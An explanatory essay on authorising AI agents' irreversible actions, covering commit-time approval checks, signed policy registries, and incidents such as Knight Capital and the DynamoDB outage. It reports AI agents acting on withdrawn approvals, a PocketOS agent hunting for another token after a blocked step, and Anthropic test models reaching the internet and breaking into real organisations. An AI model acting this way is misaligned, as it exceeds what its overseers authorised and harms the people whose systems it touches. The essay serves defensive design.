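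Shu's full check did much worse on another team's test suite. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) presents 2,560 simulated attacks on a chain of security controls, and the full check let 25% of them take effect because it didn't look for some of the faults. Shu's reconstruction of Santos-Grueiro's design let through 44.5%. Santos-Grueiro objects that the reconstruction used a different policy and a different executing service, and that the suite includes faults outside the rule's scope. Zheng and Yang's own system stopped every attack, but they also wrote the suite. A commit-time check catches the changes it is designed to detect, and each of these designs covers a different set of changes.

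### Reservations between services

A single lock cannot cover two companies' computers. If the approval service belongs to the company and the disk to a cloud provider, the provider's latest information about the approval is always slightly old. Santos-Grueiro's answer is a reservation, a short-lived permission that carries the approval's authority to the provider:

1. The approval service checks the whole justification for deleting vol-17.
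2. It issues a reservation that names the approval, the exact deletion, the disk's version and the policy's version, and adds an expiry time and a nonce.
3. The provider confirms that the reservation is genuine and unexpired, that nobody has used its nonce, and that the disk and the policy are still at those versions.
4. In the same indivisible step, the provider marks the nonce as used and deletes the disk.

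The reservation remains valid after somebody revokes the approval behind it. Suppose the approval service issues a reservation at 10:10:00 with a lifetime of ten seconds, and the engineer withdraws approval at 10:10:03. The provider can still delete the disk for another seven seconds. If the lifetime is τ and each clock is within ε of the correct time, the deletion can happen up to τ + 2ε after the reservation was issued, or 10.002 seconds in this example if the clocks are accurate to a millisecond. The provider can also delete the disk after a dependency is no longer complete or a path is no longer eligible, because the approval service checks these only when it issues the reservation.

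A company that needs withdrawals to take effect immediately must let the approval service cancel reservations, or have both services commit to the deletion together. Zheng and Yang's system takes the first approach and checks for revocation again just before the action takes effect. The whole process took a median of 7.17 milliseconds on their test machine. But the provider can act on a withdrawal only after learning of it, so a withdrawn approval can still be used if the connection is slow or broken. When Santos-Grueiro ran the published code, the check also failed to stop a permit for version 7 of a ticket from being used at version 8.

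Making the reservation very short also causes failures. In one test, a single program handled 16 requests at once with a limit of 100 milliseconds. Almost none succeeded, because the program typically took 342 milliseconds to pass a reservation on. When each request had its own program, about 96% succeeded within 100 milliseconds and nearly all within 300. A lifetime of about a second would therefore be ample for vol-17 on similar equipment. A longer lifetime doesn't help when many requests concern the same record. Only one in 16 then succeeded, because the first change raised the version number and made the other reservations outdated.

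Santos-Grueiro reports that CommitGate added at most 0.63 milliseconds to the typical time for the first check, compared with a simpler program that also used reservations. Because of that baseline, the figure doesn't include all the time that checking again adds. The whole process, from first check to completed change, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, which is negligible beside the seconds a model takes to choose a tool call.

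Revoking the agent's credential does not cancel a request the provider has already received. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) adds that the company should keep counting a timed-out request against the agent's allowance until it learns the outcome. If an agent is allowed to buy one item and its first order times out, the allowance has to stay reserved, or the agent could buy a second. An idempotency key is less reliable here than in ordinary software, because after a timeout an agent may change the arguments, split the order or switch to another tool, and the service will treat the result as a new request.

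### What agent products do with an approval

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories about now-fixed flaws in the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In each, an agent took an action with lasting effects that an approval had not covered. In five cases, the approval remained in force after the facts it depended on had changed. In one of these, the operator tightened the policy while an action was waiting in a queue, but the action still ran.

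In the other 12 advisories, nothing had changed. The product treated the approval as broader than it was, for example by accepting an approval for one computer on another. Fetching fresh facts would not have prevented these failures, because the approval was not bound to exactly what had been approved. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro chose and classified them, so the proportions may not hold for other products.

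He also examined how current tools treat an approval when the action finally runs.

| Tool | What happens at execution |
|---|---|
| LangChain's approval feature | It matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in the list |
| OpenHands | It runs every waiting action once the user confirms |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | It looks up a decision tied to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments |
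| Claude Code | It checks again where a file path leads when it opens the file, according to its documentation |
| Codex | Its documentation does not specify what a one-time approval covers |

LangChain and OpenHands do not recheck the approval policy or the outside world before they run the tool. The OpenAI and Anthropic products each check one of the five conditions, for certain kinds of call. A company that uses any of them for high-stakes actions therefore needs its own check at the service that executes them.

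In one test with LangChain, an approval went out of date without an attacker or any outside change. Five models each proposed two edits to a ticket in one message, and the approver accepted both while the ticket was at version 7. The first edit moved the ticket to version 8, so it no longer matched what the approver had seen when accepting the second edit. LangChain made the second edit every time. With CommitGate and a protected ticket service, the second edit was refused every time, and two of the models then read the ticket again and obtained a new approval. An agent that asks to delete vol-17 and vol-18 together could raise the same problem if vol-18 holds the only backup of vol-17.

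### Whether agents notice a withdrawn approval

A careful agent might notice that an approval is gone, which would make the final check unnecessary. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models: the small, old Qwen2.5-7B and the much newer Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The first test used three customer-service tasks from τ-bench: changing an address, processing a return and cancelling an order. In each task, the agent lost permission just before the first change. Without protection, the four newer models completed all 12 runs and made an unauthorised change in each. The benchmark's official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the database. When the agents received notice that they had lost permission, none made the change.

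The larger test had 18 tasks in which agents made lasting changes to local services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. After the agent had begun, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent was told nothing, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often the agents completed the task with an unauthorised change when nothing else stopped them.

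| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The first column is partly unfair to the models because they had no way to discover the change in 22 of the 36 cases. In the other 14, rereading the record would have revealed it, but GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in eight and Sonnet in nine. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol most, because that model checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Sonnet did so in only 12, and its unauthorised completions fell by much less. The best models usually obey a withdrawal they have seen, but most of them don't check for one. Even a model that always checked could miss a withdrawal made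 after its last check.

Fable's figures are the least reliable. Anthropic's service refused 107 of Fable's 288 runs under a cybersecurity rule that also blocks harmless work, so the remaining runs are a selected group.

When the same services checked the approval at the commit point, no unauthorised change went through. This result was guaranteed, because the service and the scoring program applied the same rule. It is evidence that the software worked as intended, but little evidence that the rule is right. The agents' behaviour after a refusal is more informative. In 42 of each model's 108 runs, there was a legitimate way to finish, such as renewing an outdated fact. GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 30 of those runs and Sonnet in only 16. A refusal at the last moment therefore often means that the task fails, even when the agent could have completed it.

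A further test used OpenHands, a coding agent, on two old bugs in a widely used Python library. The agent fixed the bug, ran the tests and published the result to production, or to staging if it had lost permission for production. Each model did both tasks twice under each condition. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet behaved almost identically:

- With a valid approval, they published to production in all 12 runs.
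- When the approval disappeared silently and the release service did not check it, they published to production in all 12 runs.
- When the service did check, it blocked production every time. The agents then published to staging in 11 runs and stopped in one.

None of them asked for the approval's status before first trying to publish. The unauthorised code also passed every test, so its quality gave no warning. The move to staging is encouraging after PocketOS, where an agent that met an obstacle went looking for another token. Here, though, the instructions named the alternative and the agent had separate permission to use it. (Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, which makes their results uninformative.)

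Santos-Grueiro wrote the policies used in all of these experiments, and no other group has repeated the experiments. The finding that agents act on approvals they no longer have is consistent across the tests, but the percentages come from a small number of artificial tasks and don't estimate how often this happens in companies.

### When a second check adds evidence

A check at the commit point is useful only if it could return a different result from the first check. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) applies this principle in a system with three checkpoints. Each checkpoint rechecks the facts that may have changed, and passing an earlier one never exempts a request from a later one. For vol-17, the problems a second check can catch depend on the data it reads.

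| What the second check reads | What it can catch |
|---|---|
| The gate's earlier verdict, "allowed" | A missing or altered verdict |
| The stored fact, "in use by: none" | A mistake in how the gate applied its rule |
| A new answer from the database service | Anything the service has recorded since 10:00 |
| A new answer, and the provider's own record of which server is using the disk | The same, and some errors in the database service's list |

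Only the last two would save the customer database. A signed verdict can still be out of date. The gate must also use the current policy, since an old policy file would make the comparison unreliable.

Checking again does not help if the check receives false information. Santos-Grueiro altered CommitGate's lookup of current facts so that it always reported them as up to date. The first check then passed on all three test systems, and every change that followed was unauthorised. The executing service needs to get its facts directly from whoever owns them, not from the gate.

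Software should fetch the facts again. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that people who must reauthorise too often start granting broad, lasting approvals, so the engineer should hear about vol-17 again only if something she relied on has changed.

That requires a narrow definition of what she relied on. In one of the LangChain tests, an approval applied to a ticket's entire contents, so editing a field nobody had read cancelled it, and every model had legitimate changes refused. In another experiment, CommitGate refused all nine harmless cases when it used one version number for a whole service, and none when it tracked only the facts relevant to each change. For vol-17, a new database on the disk should cancel the approval, but a spelling correction in the disk's description should not.

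## Corrupted records and out-of-date configuration

A check at the commit point still relies on stored records, such as the registry that lists `delete_volume` as irreversible. Suppose the agent asks to delete vol-17, and the gate looks up the operation and finds "routine" instead. This could have happened in three ways:

- *Altered.* An attacker who gained access to the registry's storage changed the entry.
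- *Wrong when written.* An administrator who is allowed to edit the registry meant to reclassify `detach_volume` and changed the wrong line.
- *Out of date.* The company did treat volume deletions as routine until last month, and this gate still has the old registry.

The gate reads the same word each time, but most defences deal with only one of these problems.

### What a signature proves

As with approvals, a valid signature doesn't show that the contents are true. An administrator who edits the wrong line signs the mistake too, and last month's registry still has a valid signature because the company issued it.

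*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes a 2008 break-in at Red Hat, which publishes a version of the Linux operating system. The intruder got Red Hat's system to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. Red Hat believed that the key had stayed safe in special hardware, but customers' computers would still have found a genuine signature on the malicious files, and Red Hat had no secure way to make those computers stop trusting them. Samuel and colleagues therefore treat the ability to get any file signed as equivalent to having the key. If a company's signing service signs whatever registry a script submits, anyone who controls the script can get a false one signed.

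### Five checks on one entry

Suppose version 41 of the registry listed `delete_volume` as routine and version 42 changed it to irreversible. The current file might look like this:

```
{
  "registry_version": 42,
  "expires": "2026-10-09T09:00:00Z",
  "delete_volume": "irreversible",
  "detach_volume": "shared_reversible"
}
```

Five checks can protect the entry for `delete_volume`:

1. **Signature.** The administrator signs the whole file, so the gate rejects it if an attacker changes "irreversible" to "routine". Signing each line separately would be weaker, because an attacker could copy the old line for `delete_volume` into the new file and every signature would still be valid.
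2. **A version number that may only rise.** The gate stores the highest version it has accepted and refuses anything lower. Once it has loaded version 42, nobody can return it to version 41. The number has to be inside the signed data, or an attacker could relabel version 41 as version 43. This check does nothing for a gate that never received version 42, or for a new gate with no earlier version to compare.
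3. **Expiry date.** Each signed file is valid for one day, and a program issues a fresh one before it expires. Suppose the gate receives version 41 at 09:00 on Monday, the company issues version 42 at 10:00, and the gate loses its connection in between. It can follow the old rule for another 23 hours, and then it must refuse serious actions. An attacker who can set the gate's clock back can extend that time.
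4. **A digest of the policy.** The gate computes a digest of the registry and rules it applied, records it with the decision and sends it with the request. The executing service gets the digest of the current policy from the policy's owner and compares the two. It refuses a deletion that the gate approved under version 41, even if the gate has no sign that its file is old. The recorded digests also help after somebody finds a wrong entry, because they show which decisions relied on it.
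5. **A second record with another owner.** The database team keeps its own list of operations that destroy data. If `delete_volume` is on that list but the registry calls it routine, the gate applies the highest-tier rule and reports the disagreement to both owners.

| Check | Altered | Wrong when written | Out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Rising version number | Misses it without a signature | Misses it | Catches it if the gate has seen a newer version |
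| Expiry date | Misses it without a signature | Misses it | Limits how long it lasts |
| Policy digest compared at execution | Catches a change to the gate's copy | Misses it, but helps find its effects | Catches it |
| Second record | Catches it | Catches it unless both owners make the same mistake | Catches it unless both records are old |

Only the second record can catch the administrator's slip before the deletion. It stops being useful if the database team copies its list from the registry.

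### The Update Framework

If a program issues a fresh signature every day, the signing key must be on a connected machine, where it is easier to steal. The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for securing software updates, reduces this risk by dividing the work among several keys. Work on it began in 2009, after two researchers found security flaws in all the popular programs for installing software on Linux. The design also applies to policy files, which reach a gate in much the same way as updates reach a computer.

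TUF gives each key one of four main roles. The last column shows what Samuel and colleagues say a thief could do with enough keys from that role alone, if the thief could also answer the computer's requests for updates.

| Role | What it signs | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that belong to each role, and how many signatures each role needs | Install malicious files |
| Targets | The digests and sizes of approved files | Nothing immediately |
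| Snapshot | The current version of every targets list | Nothing immediately |
| Timestamp | The digest of the latest snapshot, signed again at short intervals | Hide new updates until a file signed by another role expires |

A thief who lacks the root keys needs the timestamp, snapshot and targets keys to install a malicious file. Only the timestamp key has to be online. Some projects also automate the snapshot role, which leaves the targets keys to provide most of the protection.

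A gate that used TUF to fetch its registry would take these steps:

1. It notes the time and uses it for every expiry check in this update, so a file cannot expire halfway through.
2. It fetches any newer root files one version at a time and checks their signatures.
3. It fetches the timestamp file, and rejects it if the signature is wrong, the version has gone down or the file has expired.
4. It fetches the snapshot and checks its signatures, its expiry date and whether it matches the timestamp file. It rejects a snapshot in which any targets list has gone back a version or disappeared.
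5. It checks the targets list in the same way, downloads the registry and compares the registry's digest with the approved one.

An attacker who sends last month's complete set of files fails at step 3, and one who combines an old targets list with a new snapshot fails at step 5.

A role can require several signatures. Samuel and colleagues recommend this for the root and targets roles, and say that requiring even two keys gives some protection. They also warn that keys stored together are only as secure as a single key. If two engineers keep their keys in the same password vault, an attacker who breaks into it gets both keys and can sign a false registry.

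A rule that version numbers can only rise allows what The Update Framework calls a fast-forward attack. An attacker who briefly controls the right keys issues a file with an enormous version number, and computers that accept it then reject every genuine update because its version number is lower. To recover, the root role replaces the timestamp or snapshot keys, and each computer deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files. A company that adopts this rule for its registry needs a similar exception, and only its best-protected keys should be able to trigger it.

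*Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a blog post from the software-signing project Sigstore, calls the regular signing that short expiry dates require the most controversial part of TUF, because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. This criticism may be fair for ordinary software, but a gate can fall behind without any attacker, as in fault (c), and the expiry date limits the damage then too. The main drawback is that all the gates will refuse serious actions if the signing program stays broken for longer than a file's lifetime, much as a single failure spread through Google Cloud.

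None of these steps ensures that the registry is correct. Samuel and colleagues assume that a project's internal process for managing its software is secure, and their design doesn't cover it. If two engineers sign a registry with a wrong line in it, the file still passes every step.

### Knight Capital and the eighth server

A company can publish the right file and still fail to install it everywhere. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its eight order-routing servers was running old code. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settled order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

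The servers took customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges to fill them. The servers still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the code to the eighth server. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight's procedures did not require anyone to check it.

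When the flagged orders arrived on 1 August, seven of the eight servers handled them correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Signing each order would not have helped, because the orders were genuine. The same flag had different effects on different servers, and comparing the code on all eight would have shown why. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the losses.

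The danger is similar if a company runs eight copies of its gate and one still has version 41 of the registry. Seven copies hold the request to delete vol-17 and the eighth allows it. If the system sends each request to a random copy, an agent that tries five times has about an even chance of reaching the outdated copy at least once. Each copy should report the digests of its program and policy when it starts, and someone other than the person who installed it should compare them with the approved release. A copy that does not match should receive no requests.

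Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders had been filled, but the routing servers never received this information. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the servers with those coming in. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

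During the crisis, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made things worse, because Power Peg was still on those servers and the flag now started it there too. Going back to an earlier version needs the same checks as any other change. If version 43 of the registry causes trouble, the company should review the contents of version 42 and reissue them as version 44. The gates can then accept the older rules without an exception to the rule that version numbers must rise.

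Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday. The firm changed that system and added an item to a checklist but, according to the SEC, had no way of testing whether its other systems were relying on stale data.

### The AWS outage and a stale freshness check

In October 2025, an AWS program checked for old configuration too early. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how this took down DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on, in the Northern Virginia region.

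Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. At AWS, a program called the DNS Planner regularly produces a new plan listing the addresses to publish. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, work independently to put these plans into effect. Late on 19 October, two of them interfered with each other:

1. The first Enactor took a plan and checked that it was newer than the one in use. It then began updating a list of DynamoDB's names one by one, but ran into unusual delays.
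2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every name.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up process to delete plans much older than its own.
4. At about the same moment, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its only check was by then out of date.
5. The clean-up process deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and every address for DynamoDB's main name disappeared.

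The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. Customers had trouble reaching DynamoDB for nearly three hours, and problems in other services lasted into the following afternoon.

The first Enactor had applied the rule that versions may only rise, but it checked this just once, at the start. It already changed each name in a single indivisible step. Comparing the plan numbers again inside that step would probably have stopped the old plan, just as a check at the commit point stops a stale approval.

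The clean-up process made the kind of mistake that threatens vol-17. It selected a plan for deletion because the plan was old, and apparently nothing checked whether it was in use.

The outage also shows a drawback of expiry dates. A management system at AWS holds a temporary lease on each physical server and has to renew it every few minutes. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so leases ran out during the outage. When DynamoDB returned at 2:25 a.m., the system had so many leases to restore that attempts timed out, and the retries added to the queue. Engineers had to limit new work and restart machines, and the last leases were not restored until 5:28 a.m. A company with many gates can reduce this risk by giving the gates' policy files different expiry times and renewing each file well before it expires.

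AWS's customer support site also failed that night. The site normally consults a system that holds account information, and AWS had designed it to keep working if that system failed to respond. During the outage, the system instead returned invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers. A gate should also be designed to handle invalid data. If a new registry arrives with half its entries missing, or with every operation marked routine, the gate should keep using the previous version until a person has looked at the new one. If the previous version expires first, the gate should refuse serious actions.

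### Zanzibar's consistency tokens

AWS's problem was the order of two updates to the same record, but order can also matter between updates to different records, such as a document's permissions and its contents. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres et al., 2019) describes how Google handles this in the system that stores permissions for Drive, YouTube and other services. The system holds more than two trillion access lists and keeps copies in tens of data centres, which helps it answer over 95% of permission checks within 10 milliseconds. But a nearby copy may be slightly out of date.

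Checking access against out-of-date permissions can cause what the paper calls the "new enemy" problem. Alice removes Bob's access to a document, then asks Charlie to add something to it. Bob should not see the addition, but if the system checks his access against permissions from before the removal, it will let him read it.

Always checking the very latest permissions would prevent this, but it would require slow communication between distant data centres. Google instead uses a token called a zookie:

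1. When Charlie is about to save his addition, the document service asks Zanzibar whether he may edit the document. Zanzibar checks the latest permissions and returns a zookie, which encodes a time later than every permission change made so far.
2. The document service stores the zookie together with the new contents in one indivisible step.
3. When Bob tries to open the document, the service sends the zookie with its question. Zanzibar may use any copy of the permissions that is at least as new as the zookie.

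If Alice removed Bob at time T₁, the zookie encodes time T₂ and Zanzibar uses permissions from time T₃, then

T₁ < T₂ ≤ T₃,

so the permissions it uses must include Bob's removal. This depends on reliable timestamps. Alice might ask Charlie by telephone, and Zanzibar would have no record of the call, so the timestamps alone have to put the two events in the right order. Google's database, Spanner, provides timestamps with this property.

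Suppose the database team withdraws the agent's permission to delete vol-17 and then restores a customer database onto the disk. If the storage service saves a new token with the disk's new contents, later checks that use the token cannot rely on the agent's old permission.

The token is less helpful when the permission changes but the disk doesn't. If the team withdraws the agent's permission at noon and the latest token dates from the morning, a check at 12:01 could still use permissions from 11:59. Zanzibar avoids this when somebody wants to change a document by checking the latest permissions without using a token. The company should do the same check before a deletion.

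Another remedy, suggested by AuthZed, which makes a Zanzibar-modelled system called SpiceDB, is to replace the stored token whenever somebody gains or loses access, as well as when the contents change. A company running SpiceDB still has to use the tokens in its requests. In a 2024 version of its documentation, AuthZed listed the fastest available answer as the default for most requests, and warned that relying on this setting alone can allow the new enemy problem. That default may be reasonable for listing disks, but not for deleting them.

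### Configuration that nobody tested

Even a current record with a valid signature can describe an environment wrongly. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had reached the internet during tests of their hacking ability and broken into the systems of three real organisations. Another company had supplied the test environments. Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) reports that the models' instructions described the environment as simulated and without internet access. It had been connected to the internet by mistake, according to eWeek's *Claude AI Models Compromised Real Systems After Test Environment Was Misconfigured* (2026). PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* dates the earliest incidents to April, so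 the mistake had harmful effects about three months before the disclosure.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model might have been able to reach the internet. Tarre reports that it found the three incidents in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. A long period without incidents is therefore weak evidence that a barrier exists, since it may only mean that few agents have tried to cross it.

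A program inside the environment could easily test the barrier before each run by trying to connect to a harmless outside address, and the run should start only if the attempt fails. The company can test its gates in a similar way. Every hour, a program could send each copy of a gate an unapproved request to delete an empty test volume that the database service lists as production. If a copy allows the request, the company takes that copy out of service. This would expose a gate that was still using version 41, even if its status page showed version 42. Each test covers only one kind of request, so the company needs a test for each important rule.

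Knight's reviews show how easily people can confuse having a control with testing it. The SEC found that the firm's staff disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to evaluate its controls or only to confirm that the controls existed.

### Who may change the policy

Suppose two people must approve the deletion of vol-17, but one administrator can edit the registry. The administrator can mark `delete_volume` as routine, let the agent delete the disk and then change the entry back, so the deletion needs only one person's consent. The edit also exposes every other volume while it lasts, which makes it more dangerous than a single deletion. A change that loosens a rule should therefore need at least as much approval as the most serious action it would allow.

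TUF similarly requires a new root file to have enough signatures under both the old file's rules and its own. If the old file requires two signatures and the new one requires three, the new file needs at least two from the old set of keys and three from the new set. A company changing its approval rules should likewise count approvals under the old rules. Otherwise an administrator could reduce the requirement from two people to one and approve that change alone.

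This protection depends on the old keys staying secret. In August 2008 an intruder broke into the server that signed software for Fedora, another version of Linux. Samuel and colleagues report that Fedora sent out a replacement key in a package signed with the old key, which the intruder might have obtained. If so, the intruder could have sent out their own replacement key in the same way. Requiring several keys, kept in different places, makes such an attack less likely.

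It is not always obvious that a change loosens a rule. Any of these edits could release the deletion of vol-17 without touching the entry for `delete_volume`:

- adding a public key to the list of approvers
- adding the agent's account to a group of engineers
- extending the lifetime of old policy files
- telling the gate to get its list of production volumes from a different service.

A program can look for such effects by running the old and new policies on last month's requests and on a set of deliberately dangerous ones. If old(a) and new(a) are the two policies' decisions on a request a, the program should report every request in the set

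{ a : old(a) ≠ allow and new(a) = allow }.

An empty result covers only the requests that the program tried. Reviewers should treat a change as a loosening if they are unsure what it does, or if it alters the gate's program, since a new version could ignore the policy. A coding agent that can edit the repository holding the policy or the gate's program may propose changes, but its credential must not be able to approve or install them.

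Tightening a rule should be easier than loosening one. If an agent starts deleting the wrong disks, one engineer should be able to stop all deletions immediately. This can interrupt useful work, and lifting the restriction afterwards needs full approval because it loosens a rule. The engineer can avoid some of the wait for approval by giving the restriction an end date when imposing it, after which the approved policy applies again.

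The approvers also need to see what the change would do, because a changed word in a registry file is easy to miss. They are much more likely to notice the mistake if they see a message that agents will be able to delete 340 volumes, including vol-17, without approval.

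## Whether one fault can defeat several checks

The design for vol-17 now has several checks, and engineers can test whether they are enough by looking for cut sets. A cut set is a group of faults that together release a dangerous action. It is minimal if repairing any one of those faults would stop the action. "No single fault suffices" means that no minimal cut set has only one fault.

### The complete design for vol-17

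Suppose the label still reads "staging", a production database is running on the disk, and the agent asks to delete it. A cloud provider usually can't read its customers' database records, so two of the company's services look up the facts by different routes:

- The gate takes the highest tier that any source reports and asks the database service whether production uses the disk. If it does, the gate refuses.
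- The approval service asks the provider when a server last wrote to the disk and shows the answer to the engineers. If they approve, it signs an approval for this exact deletion.

The provider deletes the disk only if it receives both the gate's authorisation and the signed approval. It also checks that the approval is still valid and that the gate applied the current policy.

| Single fault | What still stops the deletion |
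|---|---|
| The registry lists `delete_volume` as routine | The gate learns from the database service that production uses the disk |
| The agent cites an invented approval | The provider finds no valid signature |
| The gate runs last month's policy | The provider sees the wrong policy digest and has no signed approval |
| The database service's list omits vol-17 | The engineers see that a server wrote to the disk a minute ago |
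| An attacker controls the gate | The engineers see the recent writes and refuse |
| The provider's record of writes is wrong | The gate refuses because vol-17 is on the database service's list |
| The engineers approve without reading | The gate refuses, for the same reason |
| An attacker controls the approval service | The gate refuses, for the same reason |
| The provider deletes the disk by its own mistake | Nothing |

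The fault in the last row is a cut set of size one, meaning it can cause the failure on its own, and no check in front of the provider can remove it. The provider is part of the trusted base, and only a copy of the data outside its control protects against its mistakes. The company can say that none of the other faults in the table is enough on its own to cause the failure.

Some pairs of faults are harmless too.

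| Two faults together | Result |
|---|---|
| The registry is wrong and the agent invents an approval | Refused |
| The list omits vol-17 and an attacker controls the gate | Refused, because the engineers still see the recent writes |
| The record of writes is wrong and the engineers don't read it | Refused, because the gate still has the list |
| The list omits vol-17 and the engineers approve without reading | Deleted |
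| An attacker controls both the gate and the approval service | Deleted |

The pattern is easier to see in symbols. Let L mean that the list omits vol-17 and G that an attacker controls the gate. Let W mean that the record of writes is wrong, E that the engineers don't read, and A that an attacker controls the approval service. Leaving aside the provider's own mistakes,

deleted ⇔ (L ∨ G) ∧ (W ∨ E ∨ A).

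One fault from each bracket is necessary, so there are six minimal cut sets, each containing two faults. None of them includes the corrupted registry, the invented approval or the old policy. Even if all three of these faults occurred together, the provider would have no valid approval.

Now suppose the company manages the gate and the approval service through one administrator account. Anyone who steals its password can install software on both. If X stands for the stolen account, the formula becomes

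deleted ⇔ (L ∨ G ∨ X) ∧ (W ∨ E ∨ A ∨ X).

X satisfies both brackets, so it is a cut set of size one and the guarantee no longer holds. Both programs work exactly as before, and neither table shows the problem, because they list what can go wrong with each service but not what the services depend on.

To find such faults, the company has to list what each side depends on, including its accounts, login system, installation tools, software libraries and sources of facts. Anything on both lists may be a cut set by itself. The search has to go beyond the obvious items, because separate administrator accounts, for example, don't help much if both send their password resets to the same mailbox.

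Cut sets also change with circumstances. If the company stops the database for a month during a migration, the provider will correctly report that no server has written to the disk recently, and the engineers will have no reason to refuse. A wrong list is then enough to lose the data. Showing the engineers how much data the disk holds, as well as the date of the last write, would help them catch the error.

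### The arithmetic of two checks

Cut sets show which combinations of faults are dangerous but not how often they occur. Suppose the gate and the approval process each miss one dangerous request in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same request one time in 10,000 (100 × 100).

Reliability engineers often allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each check's misses come from causes that make both checks miss together, and that the rest are independent. If each check misses a fraction p of dangerous requests, the fraction that gets past both is approximately

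βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If each of two checks misses with probability p = 0.01 and a tenth of those misses are shared (β = 0.1), shared misses add 0.001 to the probability that both checks miss, and independent misses add 0.009², or 0.000081. The total is 0.001081, or about one in 925. That is almost eleven times the probability for fully independent checks, and shared misses account for 93% of it.

| Arrangement, with each check missing 1 in 100 | Dangerous requests that pass every check |
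|---|---|
| Two checks that share no misses | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two checks that share a tenth of their misses | 1 in 925 |
| Three checks that all share the same tenth | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two checks that share a hundredth of their misses | 1 in 5,050 |

A third check of the same kind adds almost no protection, while removing most of the causes of failure that the first two share makes that pair five times better. The company should therefore pay to separate the two checks before it buys another.

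β is hard to estimate. Engineers usually estimate it from past failures of similar equipment, and hardly any company has such records for its agents' gates. Testing is also slow, because to be 95% confident that fewer than one dangerous request in 10,000 gets through, a company would have to send about 30,000 realistic dangerous requests and see every one refused. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for systems that must be far more reliable than this, no experiment could justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

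These probabilities also describe only requests that arise in ordinary work, whereas an attacker looks for a request that both checks miss. Suppose the gate and the approval service read volume names with the same library, which misreads names containing a rare character. That flaw might cause one accidental deletion in a million requests, but an attacker who discovers it can use it every time. Multiplying the two miss rates therefore doesn't measure the risk from an attacker. The cut sets remain useful, because the company can still ask what an attacker would have to control and how hard it would be to gain control of each item.

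### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Having a different person write each check seems a natural way to keep the checks from failing together. Software engineers tried this with N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification and the system uses the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports a test of whether such programs fail independently.

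Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor and report the conditions behind the decision, for a total of 241 yes-or-no answers. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not filter out mistakes the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

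Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight did. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 cases with at least two failures.

Programmers working far apart still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million tests, and an Irvine program failed on all 323. The Irvine program failed on only 936 tests in total, so independent failures would have coincided less than once on average.

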